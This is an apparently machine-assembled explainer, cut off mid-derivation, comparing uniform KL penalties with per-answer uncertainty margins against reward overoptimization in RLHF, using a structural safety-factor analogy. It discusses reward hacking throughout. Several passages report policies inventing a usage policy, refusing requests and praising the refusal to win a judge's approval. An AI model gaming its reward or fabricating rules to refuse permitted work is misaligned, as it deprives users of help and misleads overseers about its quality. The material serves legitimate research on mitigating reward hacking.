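# Blanket KL penalties and calibrated uncertainty margins in reward optimization, compared with safety factors in structural codes

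## Learned rewards, their errors and two ways to guard against them

Developers usually finish training a language model with reward optimization. The model writes answers, a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring model learned from a limited number of human or machine judgements, so some of its scores are wrong, and with enough training the language model learns to exploit the errors. Developers have two main remedies. A KL penalty subtracts from the reward, at one fixed rate, for any departure from the way the model answered before reward optimization. An uncertainty margin lowers each answer's score according to how uncertain that score is. Structural engineers faced a similar choice when they replaced a single factor of safety with several factors, each fitted to the uncertainty of one kind of load or strength.

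### From comparisons to a score

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model. To give a preference, a judge compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, which is easier than giving each answer a mark. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number, the score r.

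The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects scores to choices:

P(judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

An exercise in Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two answers scores of 3.0 and 1.2. The difference is 1.8, so the formula gives an 86% chance that a judge picks the higher-scoring answer. Training fits the scores to judges' recorded choices. For each comparison, it computes the probability that the current scores give to the judge's choice, takes the negative logarithm of that probability as the loss, and adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss. With Bista's numbers, the loss is 0.15 if the judge chose the 3.0 answer and 1.95 if the judge chose the other.

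Only the difference between scores enters the formula. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so a reward of 3.0 means nothing on its own. Two reward models can therefore agree on every comparison even if one scores every response higher than the other. Treating this gap as uncertainty gives too large a figure unless the scores are centred first. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating the uncertainty of reward models, accounts for this problem.

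### Optimizing the score, and what goes wrong

A language model here is a policy, which gives a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt. Reinforcement learning starts from the reference policy, which is the model before reward optimization. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model gives each whole answer one score, and an update shifts probability towards the answers that scored better.

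Best-of-n selection has much the same effect without training. It draws n answers from the reference policy, scores them, and returns the highest-scoring one. Increasing n optimizes the reward harder, just as more training does.

Either way, optimization raises the proxy reward, which is the score from the reward model. The true reward is the quality the designers want, and it can't be measured directly. Fresh human judgements come closest, but they cost too much to collect in bulk. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this problem by treating a large reward model as the "gold" standard. That model labelled the comparisons used to train smaller proxy models, and its score served as the true reward. Many later experiments use the same setup.

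Overoptimization occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues measured this pattern in detail. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does the same task worse on new data. An overoptimized model has improved at the task it was trained on, but that task differs slightly from the intended one. His examples include long, confident answers that help nobody and the repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

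Part of the problem comes from selecting the highest-scoring answer. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the item's value most. As best-of-n draws more answers, it becomes more likely that the winning answer was chosen because of an error in its score.

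Selection alone does not explain a fall in the true reward, though. Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true reward then rises by a fixed fraction of any increase in the proxy reward. This fraction is the variance of the true reward divided by the sum of the variances of the true reward and the noise. If the two variances are equal, the expected true reward rises half as much as the proxy. Under these assumptions, more optimization never lowers the expected true reward. Since the true reward does fall in experiments, either the noise must have a different distribution or the error must depend on which answers the policy is giving.

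Khalaf and colleagues also prove that, for best-of-n and a broad family of related methods, the true reward rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction exactly once. The case that matters here is a rise followed by a fall, which has a single best stopping point. Finding that point requires some information about the true reward.

### Measuring departure from the reference policy

KL divergence measures how far the new policy π has moved from the reference policy π_ref:

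KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ), summed over all answers y

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For example, a prompt has only three possible answers, and the reference policy gives A with probability 0.8 and B and C with probability 0.1 each. After training, the probabilities are 0.351, 0.324 and 0.324 (rounded). Answer A contributes 0.351 × ln(0.351/0.8) = −0.29, and B and C contribute 0.324 × ln(0.324/0.1) = 0.38 each, for a total of 0.47 nats. If the policy had moved entirely to B, the divergence would be ln(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats. Putting weight on answers that the reference policy rarely gave increases the divergence.

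Best-of-n doesn't change the model, but it still has a KL divergence from the reference policy because the answers it returns follow a different distribution. Gao and colleagues compute this divergence as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) treats as an upper bound. The divergence grows slowly with the number of answers sampled. It is at most 0.64 nats for the best of 4 answers, about 6 for the best of 1,000, and about 10 for the best of 60,000.

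### Noise in the judgements and ignorance about answers

A reward model's score can be uncertain for two reasons. Judges disagree with one another and with themselves, and more data doesn't remove this noise, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. The model may also have seen too few comparisons involving answers of a given kind. This ignorance is called epistemic uncertainty, and more comparisons of that kind reduce it.

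An average prediction of 50% can reflect noise in the judgments or disagreement between the reward models. If several models all predict a 50% chance that a judge prefers answer 1, they agree that the judges are split, and the whole variance of the outcome (0.25) is noise. If half the models instead predict 95% and the other half 5%, the average is still 50% and the total variance still 0.25, but the usual decomposition, which *RewardUQ* sets out, assigns 0.20 of it to disagreement between the models and only 0.05 to noise. The second case calls for collecting more comparisons before trusting the score.

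*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) shows this disagreement in practice. Ten reward models gave different scores to the same answer, and even models with identical configurations were inconsistent with each other. Reward models typically learn from hundreds of thousands of comparisons, far less data than the language models they score are trained on.

Optimizing a policy against a reward model makes the reward model's scores less reliable. In the standard set-up, which *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) follows, both answers in every comparison come from the reference policy, the model that training starts from. The reward model therefore learns about the answers that the reference policy tends to give. As training moves the policy away from the reference policy, it produces answers unlike any in the comparisons,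 and the reward model has to extrapolate to score them.

In the Bradley-Terry model, all the noise is in the judge's choice. Each answer has one fixed true score, so any uncertainty about that score is ignorance. Some researchers instead put random variation into the reward itself, which pulls predicted preferences towards 50%. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, objects that developers normally absorb annotators' inconsistency when fitting the reward model and then discard it during policy optimization, and proposes discounting rewards for both this inconsistency and ignorance of the true score. Ignorance matters more for guarding against overoptimization, because if judges are evenly split between two answers, equal scores are correct.

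### The two remedies

Written side by side, the objectives differ in one term:

| Remedy | What training maximizes |
|---|---|
| KL penalty | expected proxy reward − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref) |
| Uncertainty margin | expected value of (proxy reward − m), where m depends on the prompt and the answer |

The KL coefficient τ is the penalty per nat of divergence from the reference policy. A high τ keeps the policy near the reference, and a low one leaves it freer to move toward higher scores. Developers also think of the divergence as a KL budget, K, to use for improvement. The margin m is commonly k times the standard deviation of the score across an ensemble of several separately trained reward models.

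The KL penalty is larger for rare answers than for common ones, so it is not strictly a "flat rate". But its size depends only on the two policies, not on how reliable the reward model is for a given answer.

The three-answer example shows what follows. Let A have a proxy reward of 0 and let B and C both have 2. The score of C, however, is a guess, with a standard deviation of 2.0 against 0.2 for the others, and its true reward is −2. For the KL-penalized objective the best policy has a known form, which Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, restate: multiply the reference probability of each answer by e^(r/τ) and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. With τ = 1 and k = 1:

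| Answer | Reference probability | Proxy reward | Standard deviation | True reward | Probability with KL penalty only | Probability with both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.10 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 2.0 | −2 | 0.32 | 0.07 |

With the KL penalty alone, expected proxy reward rises from 0.4 to 1.3 but expected true reward stays at exactly zero, because the policy moves equally towards the good answer and the bad one. Adding the margin raises expected true reward to 0.74. The margin alone would put all the probability on B, for a true reward of 2.

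This argument for margins depends on the standard deviations being right. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* gives its own toy problem with three possible answers. A policy chosen without variance information has a 39% chance of doing worse than the uniform policy it started from, and using that information lowers the chance to 0.15%. Outside toy problems, the variances are unknown and have to be estimated.

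Suppose every member of the ensemble had made the same mistake about C, so that the standard deviation for C was also 0.2. (Hahami and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensemble members shared failures.) The margin would then subtract 0.2 from the reward of all three answers, which has no effect because only differences between rewards matter. The combined policy would be the same as in the KL-only column. Without the KL penalty, B and C would tie, and nothing would stop the policy from moving entirely to C, for a true reward of −2.

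An equal deduction from every reward therefore gives no protection. A uniform allowance has to penalize movement away from the reference model, as the KL penalty does. The example also shows that the two remedies combine easily. Training can maximize the reduced reward and penalize KL divergence at the same time, and Hahami and colleagues work with that objective.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, similarly divide existing mitigations into those that keep the policy near a reference and those that improve the proxy. They object that constraints on the policy also suppress valuable improvement (answer B in the example), while better proxies typically need extra data, models or training stages. Their method changes the reward and has no explicit KL penalty, although by Lambert's account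 most RLHF implementations as of 2026 include one.

### The engineering counterpart

A structural engineer compares load, the forces a structure must carry, with strength, the forces it can resist, and knows neither exactly. A single factor of safety covers all of this uncertainty. If the factor is 1.6, a floor that must carry 100 units of load needs a strength of 160, whatever the load consists of. With partial factors, each source of uncertainty gets its own factor. For example, an engineer might multiply the floor's own weight, which is fairly predictable, by 1.2, multiply the weight of people and furniture by 1.6, and count on only 90% of the calculated strength. A floor with 60 units of its own weight and 40 units of people and furniture then needs a calculated strength of 151. A floor with 20 and 80 units needs 169, because more of the same total load is less predictable.

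The KL coefficient resembles the single safety factor because one number has to cover every source of error. Answer-specific margins resemble partial factors. Code writers came to prefer partial factors, which is some reason to favour margins, but they had measurements of loads and materials from which to set their numbers. A margin taken from a mistaken ensemble can give no protection on the answer that most needs it. When does one uniform allowance protect better than many specific ones, and what must developers measure before they can set either?

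## How a uniform KL penalty limits optimization, and where it fails

The best policy under a KL penalty has an exact formula, so we can use algebra to work out much of what the penalty can and can't prevent. The formula uses only how often the reference policy gave an answer and how highly the reward model scored it, regardless of whether that score is right.

### The policy that the penalty produces

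For a single prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

Σ π(y) · r(y) − τ · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The three-answer example used the solution without proof. With Z as the total that makes the probabilities sum to one, it is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/τ) / Z

Rewriting the objective in terms of π* instead of π_ref makes the reward terms cancel, which leaves

τ · ln Z − τ · KL(π ‖ π*)

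The first term is the same for every policy. The second is a KL divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when π and π* are identical. So π* maximizes the penalized objective, with a value of τ ln Z. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives the same formula and notes that a hard cap on divergence from the reference policy has a solution of the same form. Choosing a penalty weight τ or a cap K therefore selects a policy from the same family.

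π* multiplies the odds of one answer against another by e^(difference in score/τ). An error in the score affects this exponent exactly as real quality does. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the score of C was four points too high. This error alone multiplies the odds of C against A by e⁴, or about 55, at τ = 1, and by about 3,000 at τ = 0.5.

The formula also determines how much the proxy reward rises. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the gain depends on the KL divergence in both directions, from the new policy to the reference and back. Averaging ln(π*/π_ref) under each policy shows that the proxy reward rises by τ times the sum of the two divergences. In the three-answer example, the divergences were 0.474 and 0.423 nats, and the proxy reward rose by 0.90 while the true reward did not rise.

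### How much error a budget allows

The penalty does come with a guarantee. Let δ(y) be the error in an answer's score, meaning proxy reward minus true reward, shifted so that it averages zero under the reference policy. The algebra above holds for any function of the answers, so δ can take the place of r and 1/λ the place of τ, for any positive λ. The best achievable value of E_π[δ] − KL/λ is then (1/λ) · ln E_ref[e^(λδ)]. Every policy within a budget of K nats must therefore satisfy

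E_π[δ] ≤ K/λ + (1/λ) · ln E_ref[e^(λδ)]

This is the entropy inequality, which probability theorists also know as the Donsker-Varadhan bound. To get a number from it, we need to know how common large errors are. The usual assumption is that the error is sub-Gaussian with scale σ: for every λ, ln E_ref[e^(λδ)] is at most λ²σ²/2, the value for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The right-hand side becomes K/λ + λσ²/2. It is smallest when λ = √(2K)/σ, and the result is

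rise in expected error ≤ σ√(2K)

With σ = 1 and K = 10, the expected error can rise by at most 4.5. Halving that limit requires cutting the KL budget K to a quarter.

Mroueh proves this bound for the reward itself, where it limits the possible gain. An example with normal distributions shows how conservative the bound is for the error. Suppose the true reward and the error are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1. Optimizing the proxy reward as far as possible within a KL limit of 10 nats raises it by 6.3. Half of that gain is real, so the error rises by 3.2, while the bound allows 4.5. Someone who knew only the proxy gain and the bound could guarantee a true gain of 1.9.

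The same reasoning relates the penalty coefficient τ to the KL budget K. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) subtracts the penalty τK from the upper bound on the reward gain and finds that the difference peaks at K = σ²/(2τ²), where σ is now the scale of the reward. If σ = 1, a coefficient of 0.22 corresponds to a budget of about 10 nats, and a coefficient of 0.1 to 50 nats.

### Rare answers

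In the error bound, σ is one number for the whole reference distribution, so it doesn't show which answers have the errors. A badly judged answer that the reference policy almost never gives may not appear in a sample.

Suppose the reference policy gives one particular answer once in a million attempts, the reward model scores it 10 points too high, and every other score is right. The standard deviation of the error is 0.01. A team that checked 10,000 answers from the reference policy would have a 99% chance of missing that answer, in which case it would conclude that the reward model was nearly perfect. But the guarantee requires a σ that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition, and the smallest such σ is about 1.9.

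Moving a tenth of all responses onto the bad answer produces a KL divergence of only about 1 nat, and moving all of them produces 13.8. The full shift raises the error by 10, as the bound with σ = 1.9 permits. The formula for π* shows how suddenly this can happen. If all other answers have a proxy reward of 0 and the bad one has 10, the bad answer's share rises from 2% at τ = 1 to 99.8% at τ = 0.5.

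### Heavy tails

The bound disappears if no finite σ exists. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove six theorems about heavy-tailed and light-tailed distributions, the first four of which concern KL divergence.

Their first theorem is that for any heavy-tailed distribution there is another with an arbitrarily high mean and a KL divergence from the original arbitrarily close to zero. To prove it, they pick a distant threshold t and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t, which adds about c or more to the mean. For example, if the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, raising the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds at least 10 to the average error and produces a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. With a threshold of a million, raising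 the chance to one in 100,000 adds as much to the average, and the divergence is 0.0003 nats. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t), either change would produce a divergence of about 10 nats.

The second theorem shows that if the tails are light, limiting the divergence limits how much the mean can rise, and the rise shrinks to zero as the divergence does. The third extends the first to language models, which generate an answer one token at a time and receive a reward for the finished text. Together, the theorems imply that if the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is not, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence while being no better than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

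The fourth theorem is more favourable. If the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, then lowering τ towards zero raises the true reward without limit. The first three theorems don't need independence, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate it. They also show that independence can't be replaced by the weaker condition that the error averages zero at every level of true reward. For example, the true reward could be normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the error could meet this condition but be large for answers whose true reward is between −1 and 1 and absent for all others. The highest scores then belong almost entirely to answers in that range, so selecting harder can't lift the average true reward above 1.

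Kwa and colleagues tested whether two real reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, are heavy-tailed. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal in two of these three tests, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token strings that Starling would score too highly. The best one scored only two or three points above ordinary text, and its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. Using it for 1% of answers would increase the KL divergence by 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03.

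This evidence is about the scores and only indirectly about the errors, but light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors. If the errors are light-tailed, heavy tails can't explain the overoptimization seen in experiments. Kwa and colleagues attribute it to dependence, meaning that the answers with the largest errors also tend to be bad. The one-in-a-million example is a case of dependence, since the penalty fails even though the error is bounded.

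### Experiments with the penalty alone

Gao and colleagues measured the true reward against the distance travelled. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion, learned from 90,000 comparisons. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gold reward:

| Method | Gold reward gained at distance d | Distance at the peak |
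|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(a − b·d) | a/(2b) |
| Reinforcement learning | d(a − b·ln d) | e^(a/b − 1) |

The coefficients a and b depend on the proxy and on the method. For best-of-n, they changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and for reinforcement learning, a single value of a worked for all sizes. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe KL budget for one method is a poor guide to a safe budget for the other.

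In most of these runs the KL coefficient was zero. When Gao and colleagues varied it, a penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence from the initial policy, much as stopping early would. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but brought no measurable gain in gold reward. The formula for π* predicts the higher proxy reward, because π* has the highest proxy reward of all policies at the same divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

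The same thing can happen without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges the formula for π* so that the ratio π/π_ref serves as the reward, and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven values of the KL coefficient. As the KL budget grew, GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries more often at first, then less often. With large budgets, the best results came after a quarter of the data. Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fit the results well.

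A uniform KL penalty has also failed to prevent reward hacking in newer models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. They then optimized an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a 14-billion-parameter judge that gave its score without reasoning first, with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. At every weight, the gold judge's scores deteriorated while the training judge's scores stayed high.

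A sweep like this can't show that every weight fails, because a large enough τ trivially succeeds by returning the policy to the reference, where there is nothing to hack. GRPO, the training method here, compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same prompt and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the scores. A weight of 0.1 therefore subtracts roughly a tenth of a standard deviation per nat, and the earlier formula would put the optimum near 50 nats. The sweep covered light to moderate penalties, so it doesn't show whether a heavier one would have left room for useful improvement.

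The gold judge was fallible too. Liu and colleagues trained policies against reasoning judges, and these policies earned high gold scores by refusing requests, inventing a usage policy that prohibited those requests, and praising the refusal. Experiments that treat a stronger model's score as the true reward can therefore miss some reward hacking.

### Training without the penalty

Where a rule checks the result, developers can drop the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues set the KL weight to zero when training their reasoning judges because including the penalty didn't improve performance. The reward was −1 for an invalid score. For a valid score, it was 1 minus a fraction that grew with the squared distance from the gold judge's score, so a score of 7 earned 0.95 when the gold judge's score was 9.

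Unlike a learned reward model, a rule that compares an output with a known correct value works equally well everywhere, so distance from the reference policy no longer indicates danger. The KL penalty still holds back useful changes and requires running the reference model on every answer. This reasoning does not extend to a loose rule, which a policy can satisfy without doing the task.

Liu's training still had two other controls, clipping and validation. Clipping takes the ratio of each token's probability to its probability under the policy that generated the current batch, and removes any incentive to push that ratio outside a band, in this case 0.8 to 1.3. This limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it moves in total, since ten successive increases of 30% would multiply a probability by almost 14. For validation, Liu and colleagues measured performance on held-out examples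 and kept the best version, usually from step 100 to 200. This is early stopping by direct measurement, which is easy when a rule scores the outputs.

They also left the penalty out by default when optimizing policies against learned judges. The argument from reliable rules doesn't apply to learned judges, and clipping did not prevent the reward hacking.

### Steeper uniform penalties

If the trouble is that a KL penalty lets rare answers in too cheaply, a steeper penalty is an obvious repair. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose the chi-squared divergence, which charges for the ratio π/π_ref itself and not for its logarithm. Let C be the average of this ratio over the new policy's answers. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

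average size of the error under π ≤ √( C × mean squared error under π_ref )

The inequality requires no assumption about tails, and fitting the reward model directly reduces the mean squared error under the reference policy. In the one-in-a-million example, that mean squared error is 0.0001. Moving a tenth of the responses onto the bad answer produces a KL divergence of only 1 nat, but it raises C from 1 to about 10,000. The inequality then gives an error of 1, which is exactly the actual error.

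If rewards span a range R, the best policy under a KL penalty can multiply an answer's probability by up to about e^(R/τ). Huang and colleagues' penalty, which combines KL and chi-squared terms, limits the factor to roughly 1 + R/τ. With R = 10 and τ = 0.5, the limits are 485 million and 21. The bad answer that took 99.8% of responses under the KL penalty would stay at a few in 100,000 under the combined one.

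Huang and colleagues also give an example where the data can't show which answer is best. The reference policy gives a safe answer, worth ½, half the time. Two other answers each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons; one is worth 1 and the other 0. Quite possibly neither appears in the data, and the reward model may then swap their values. With 1,000 comparisons and τ = 0.072, a KL penalty leads the policy to give the worthless answer about half the time. A larger τ helps in this simple case, but they construct a harder one in which no value of τ works well. Chi-squared regularization comes within about 1/√n of the safe answer's value. However, its best coefficient depends on quantities nobody knows in advance, and it would suppress a rare answer just as strongly if that answer were excellent.

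Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach the chi-squared divergence by a different argument. They call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and getting less true reward than the base policy did. For example, in a traffic simulation, average speed correlates with short commutes under ordinary driving, but the correlation breaks down when average speed is optimized.

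Their penalty applies to state occupancy, which is how often the policy visits each situation. In a task with many steps, small changes in each action can lead to entirely new situations while barely increasing a penalty on actions alone. Across traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and RLHF, occupancy penalties gave higher true reward than action penalties. The chi-squared version was usually less sensitive to the choice of coefficient than the KL version. However, Kwa and colleagues point out that their results also cover KL penalties on occupancy, so switching from actions to occupancy doesn't remove the heavy-tail problem.

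The framework also suggests a penalty strength, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates as σ_proxy · √(1 − ρ²), where σ_proxy is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy and ρ is the proxy's correlation with the true reward. This is the standard deviation of the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't account for. With a correlation of 0.5, the strength is 0.87 standard deviations, and with a correlation of 0.99, it is 0.14. Setting the coefficient from a measurement is closer to engineering practice than sweeping over arbitrary weights. But the same coefficient still applies to every answer, and in the one-in-a-million example, the correlation measured from a few thousand samples could be near 1.

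### The case for keeping it

All these penalties use an answer's rarity under the reference policy as a proxy for how unreliable the reward model is on that answer. This is reasonable because the reward model is usually trained on comparisons between answers sampled from the reference policy, and more comparisons should justify a larger KL budget. The proxy fails when the reward model scores common answers wrongly, for example by favouring length, because the penalty barely discourages them. It also fails when the reward model scores some rare answers accurately, because the penalty discourages them anyway.

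However, a KL penalty doesn't require us to know where the errors are. The bound σ√(2K) holds wherever they are, even if every member of an ensemble shares them. An uncertainty margin can't guarantee this. The bound does require a reliable σ, but one number for the whole distribution is easier to get right than a standard deviation for each answer.

The penalty is also very effective against high-scoring gibberish, on which a reward model has no relevant data. One such string, which Kwa and colleagues found by searching for high scores, had a log-probability of −1,340. Even under a light penalty of τ = 0.01, it would need a reward about 13 points above ordinary answers to become common, and its actual advantage was two or three points. But a light penalty lets through fluent answers whose errors the reward model rewards, because they are much more probable under the reference policy.

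Despite their theorems, Kwa and colleagues list preventing unstable behaviour among the penalty's uses. A policy kept near a working language model is less likely to collapse into repetition during training, whatever the quality of the reward model. Developers may want that protection even if they use another method to handle reward errors.

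## How an uncertainty margin for each answer works

An uncertainty margin uses an estimate for each answer, whereas a KL penalty relies on the assumption that rare answers are risky. Developers first estimate a distribution of possible rewards for the answer, then turn it into a deduction and train the policy on the reduced reward. The rest of the training procedure stays the same.

### Estimating a distribution of rewards

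The uncertainty estimate most often comes from an ensemble of reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed. The seed determines the starting values of the layer that produces the score and the order of the training comparisons. The five models learn to give similar scores to answers like those in the data, but their scores can differ on unfamiliar answers, where the data don't determine the score. If the models give an unfamiliar answer scores of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 0, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2.

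Five full reward models take up a lot of memory, so some ensembles share one language model and train only small parts separately. Each part can be a small network on top of the shared model or a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, which adds a pair of small matrices to each large weight matrix and often has less than 1% as many parameters as the full model. Members that share this much tend to give similar scores, whether or not those scores are right. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that plain LoRA ensembles gave poor uncertainty estimates, and added a training term to make the adapters differ. The term increases the sum of the singular values of the adapters' stacked matrices, a computable substitute for the stack's rank. If all the adapters were identical, the stack would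 have no higher rank than one adapter alone. Making the members differ doesn't guarantee that they differ most where they are most wrong.

A Bayesian last layer needs only one reward model. The model turns a prompt and answer into a vector z, and the score is a weighted sum of the entries of z. Instead of keeping only the best-fitting weights, the method keeps a normal distribution over all the weights that the comparisons leave plausible. In the simplified form that *RewardUQ* uses, the standard deviation of an answer's score is

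σ = √( zᵀ H⁻¹ z ), where H = a·I + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

The sum runs over the comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the vectors of the preferred and rejected answers, I is the identity matrix, and a is the strength of the prior belief that the weights are near zero. H measures how thoroughly the comparisons have tested each direction. For example, suppose z has two entries, a = 1, and in each of 99 comparisons the answers differed by 1 in the first entry and were equal in the second. H then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, so an answer with z = (1, 0) has a standard deviation of 0.1, and one with z = (0, 1) has a standard deviation of 1.

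*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) derives a similar formula as a confidence bound, assuming an infinitely wide network. Its matrix adds up the vectors of the answers, not the differences between them. If each answer had its own entry in z, this matrix would count how often each answer had appeared, and the uncertainty would shrink with the square root of the count. Real answers almost never repeat, so the formula has to use similarity between vectors instead of counts.

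Neither formula contains the judges' choices, so the formulas measure how much relevant data there is, not whether the data are right. If judges wrongly preferred the longer answer in thousands of comparisons, σ would still be small for long answers. The formulas also miss any difference between answers that z does not represent.

Quantile regression estimates the distribution directly from ratings. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) predicts 19 quantiles, from the 5th percentile to the 95th, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness. Another network then weights the attributes according to the prompt. To fit a 5th percentile, training applies a penalty of 0.95 per point when the prediction is above the rating and 0.05 per point when it is below. The average penalty is lowest when 5% of ratings lie below the prediction.

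This spread, which Dorka describes as aleatoric uncertainty, represents disagreement among raters. A margin based on it would penalize an answer that half the raters love and half dislike. A developer may want that in a chat product, but the margin could be small for an answer unlike anything in the data. To detect uncertainty caused by this lack of data, the developer would need to compare several quantile models.

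Some methods measure only how unfamiliar an answer is, without estimating the distribution. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network's error is larger on atypical answers, and the method deducts a multiple of the squared error from the reward. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations an answer lies from the centre of the reference policy's answers, allowing for correlations. Both methods measure distance inside the reward model, so an unusual wording of a familiar answer may receive only a small deduction even if its KL penalty would be large. Neither quantity is in units of reward, so someone has to choose the factor that converts it into a deduction.

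*RewardUQ* compared four methods: two kinds of ensemble, a Bayesian last layer, and one that randomly disables parts of the network. No method was best in every case, and the ranking changed with the dataset and model size. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the language model fixed did much better if that model had already learned to score answers.

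### From a distribution to a deduction

Coste and colleagues define the first three rules below, and Zhai and colleagues use the fourth. Here μ is the mean of the ensemble's scores, σ² is their variance, and λ and k are constants the developer chooses. The last column applies each rule to the odd answer with scores of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 0.

| Rule | Reduced reward | Odd answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble mean | μ | 4 |
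| Worst member | lowest score in the ensemble | 0 |
| Mean minus a multiple of the variance | μ − λσ² | 2 (λ = 0.5) |
| Mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation | μ − kσ | 0 (k = 2) |

Taking the mean cancels some of the members' separate mistakes but adds no margin for the error that remains. Coste and colleagues note that one member that badly overestimates an answer can still raise the average, and the policy can exploit that error.

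Using the lowest score in the ensemble protects against overestimating an answer as long as at least one member doesn't overestimate it. There is no constant to tune, but the size of the ensemble acts as one. If the members' scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.5 below.

The variance rule deducts relatively less for small uncertainties than the standard deviation rule does. The deduction for an answer with σ = 2 is 8 times as large as for one with σ = 0.25 under the standard deviation rule, and 64 times as large under the variance rule. Doubling every reward doubles kσ but quadruples λσ², so a value of λ that suits one reward model may be wrong for another with a different reward scale.

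The kσ rule is the easiest to check against data. For a normal distribution, μ − 1.64σ is the 5th percentile and μ − 2σ is roughly the 2nd. If the uncertainty is calibrated, the true reward should fall below μ − 2σ about 2% of the time.

### The adversary behind the rules

Hahami and colleagues derive most of these rules from one imaginary contest. The reward model supplies a distribution p of possible rewards for an answer. An adversary may replace p with a worse distribution Q, at a price of α per nat of KL divergence between them. The reduced reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

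minimum over Q of E_Q[r] + α · KL(Q ‖ p)

This is the policy's problem turned upside down. The policy raises the reward and pays to leave π_ref, while the adversary lowers the reward and pays to leave p. The same algebra therefore works. Let

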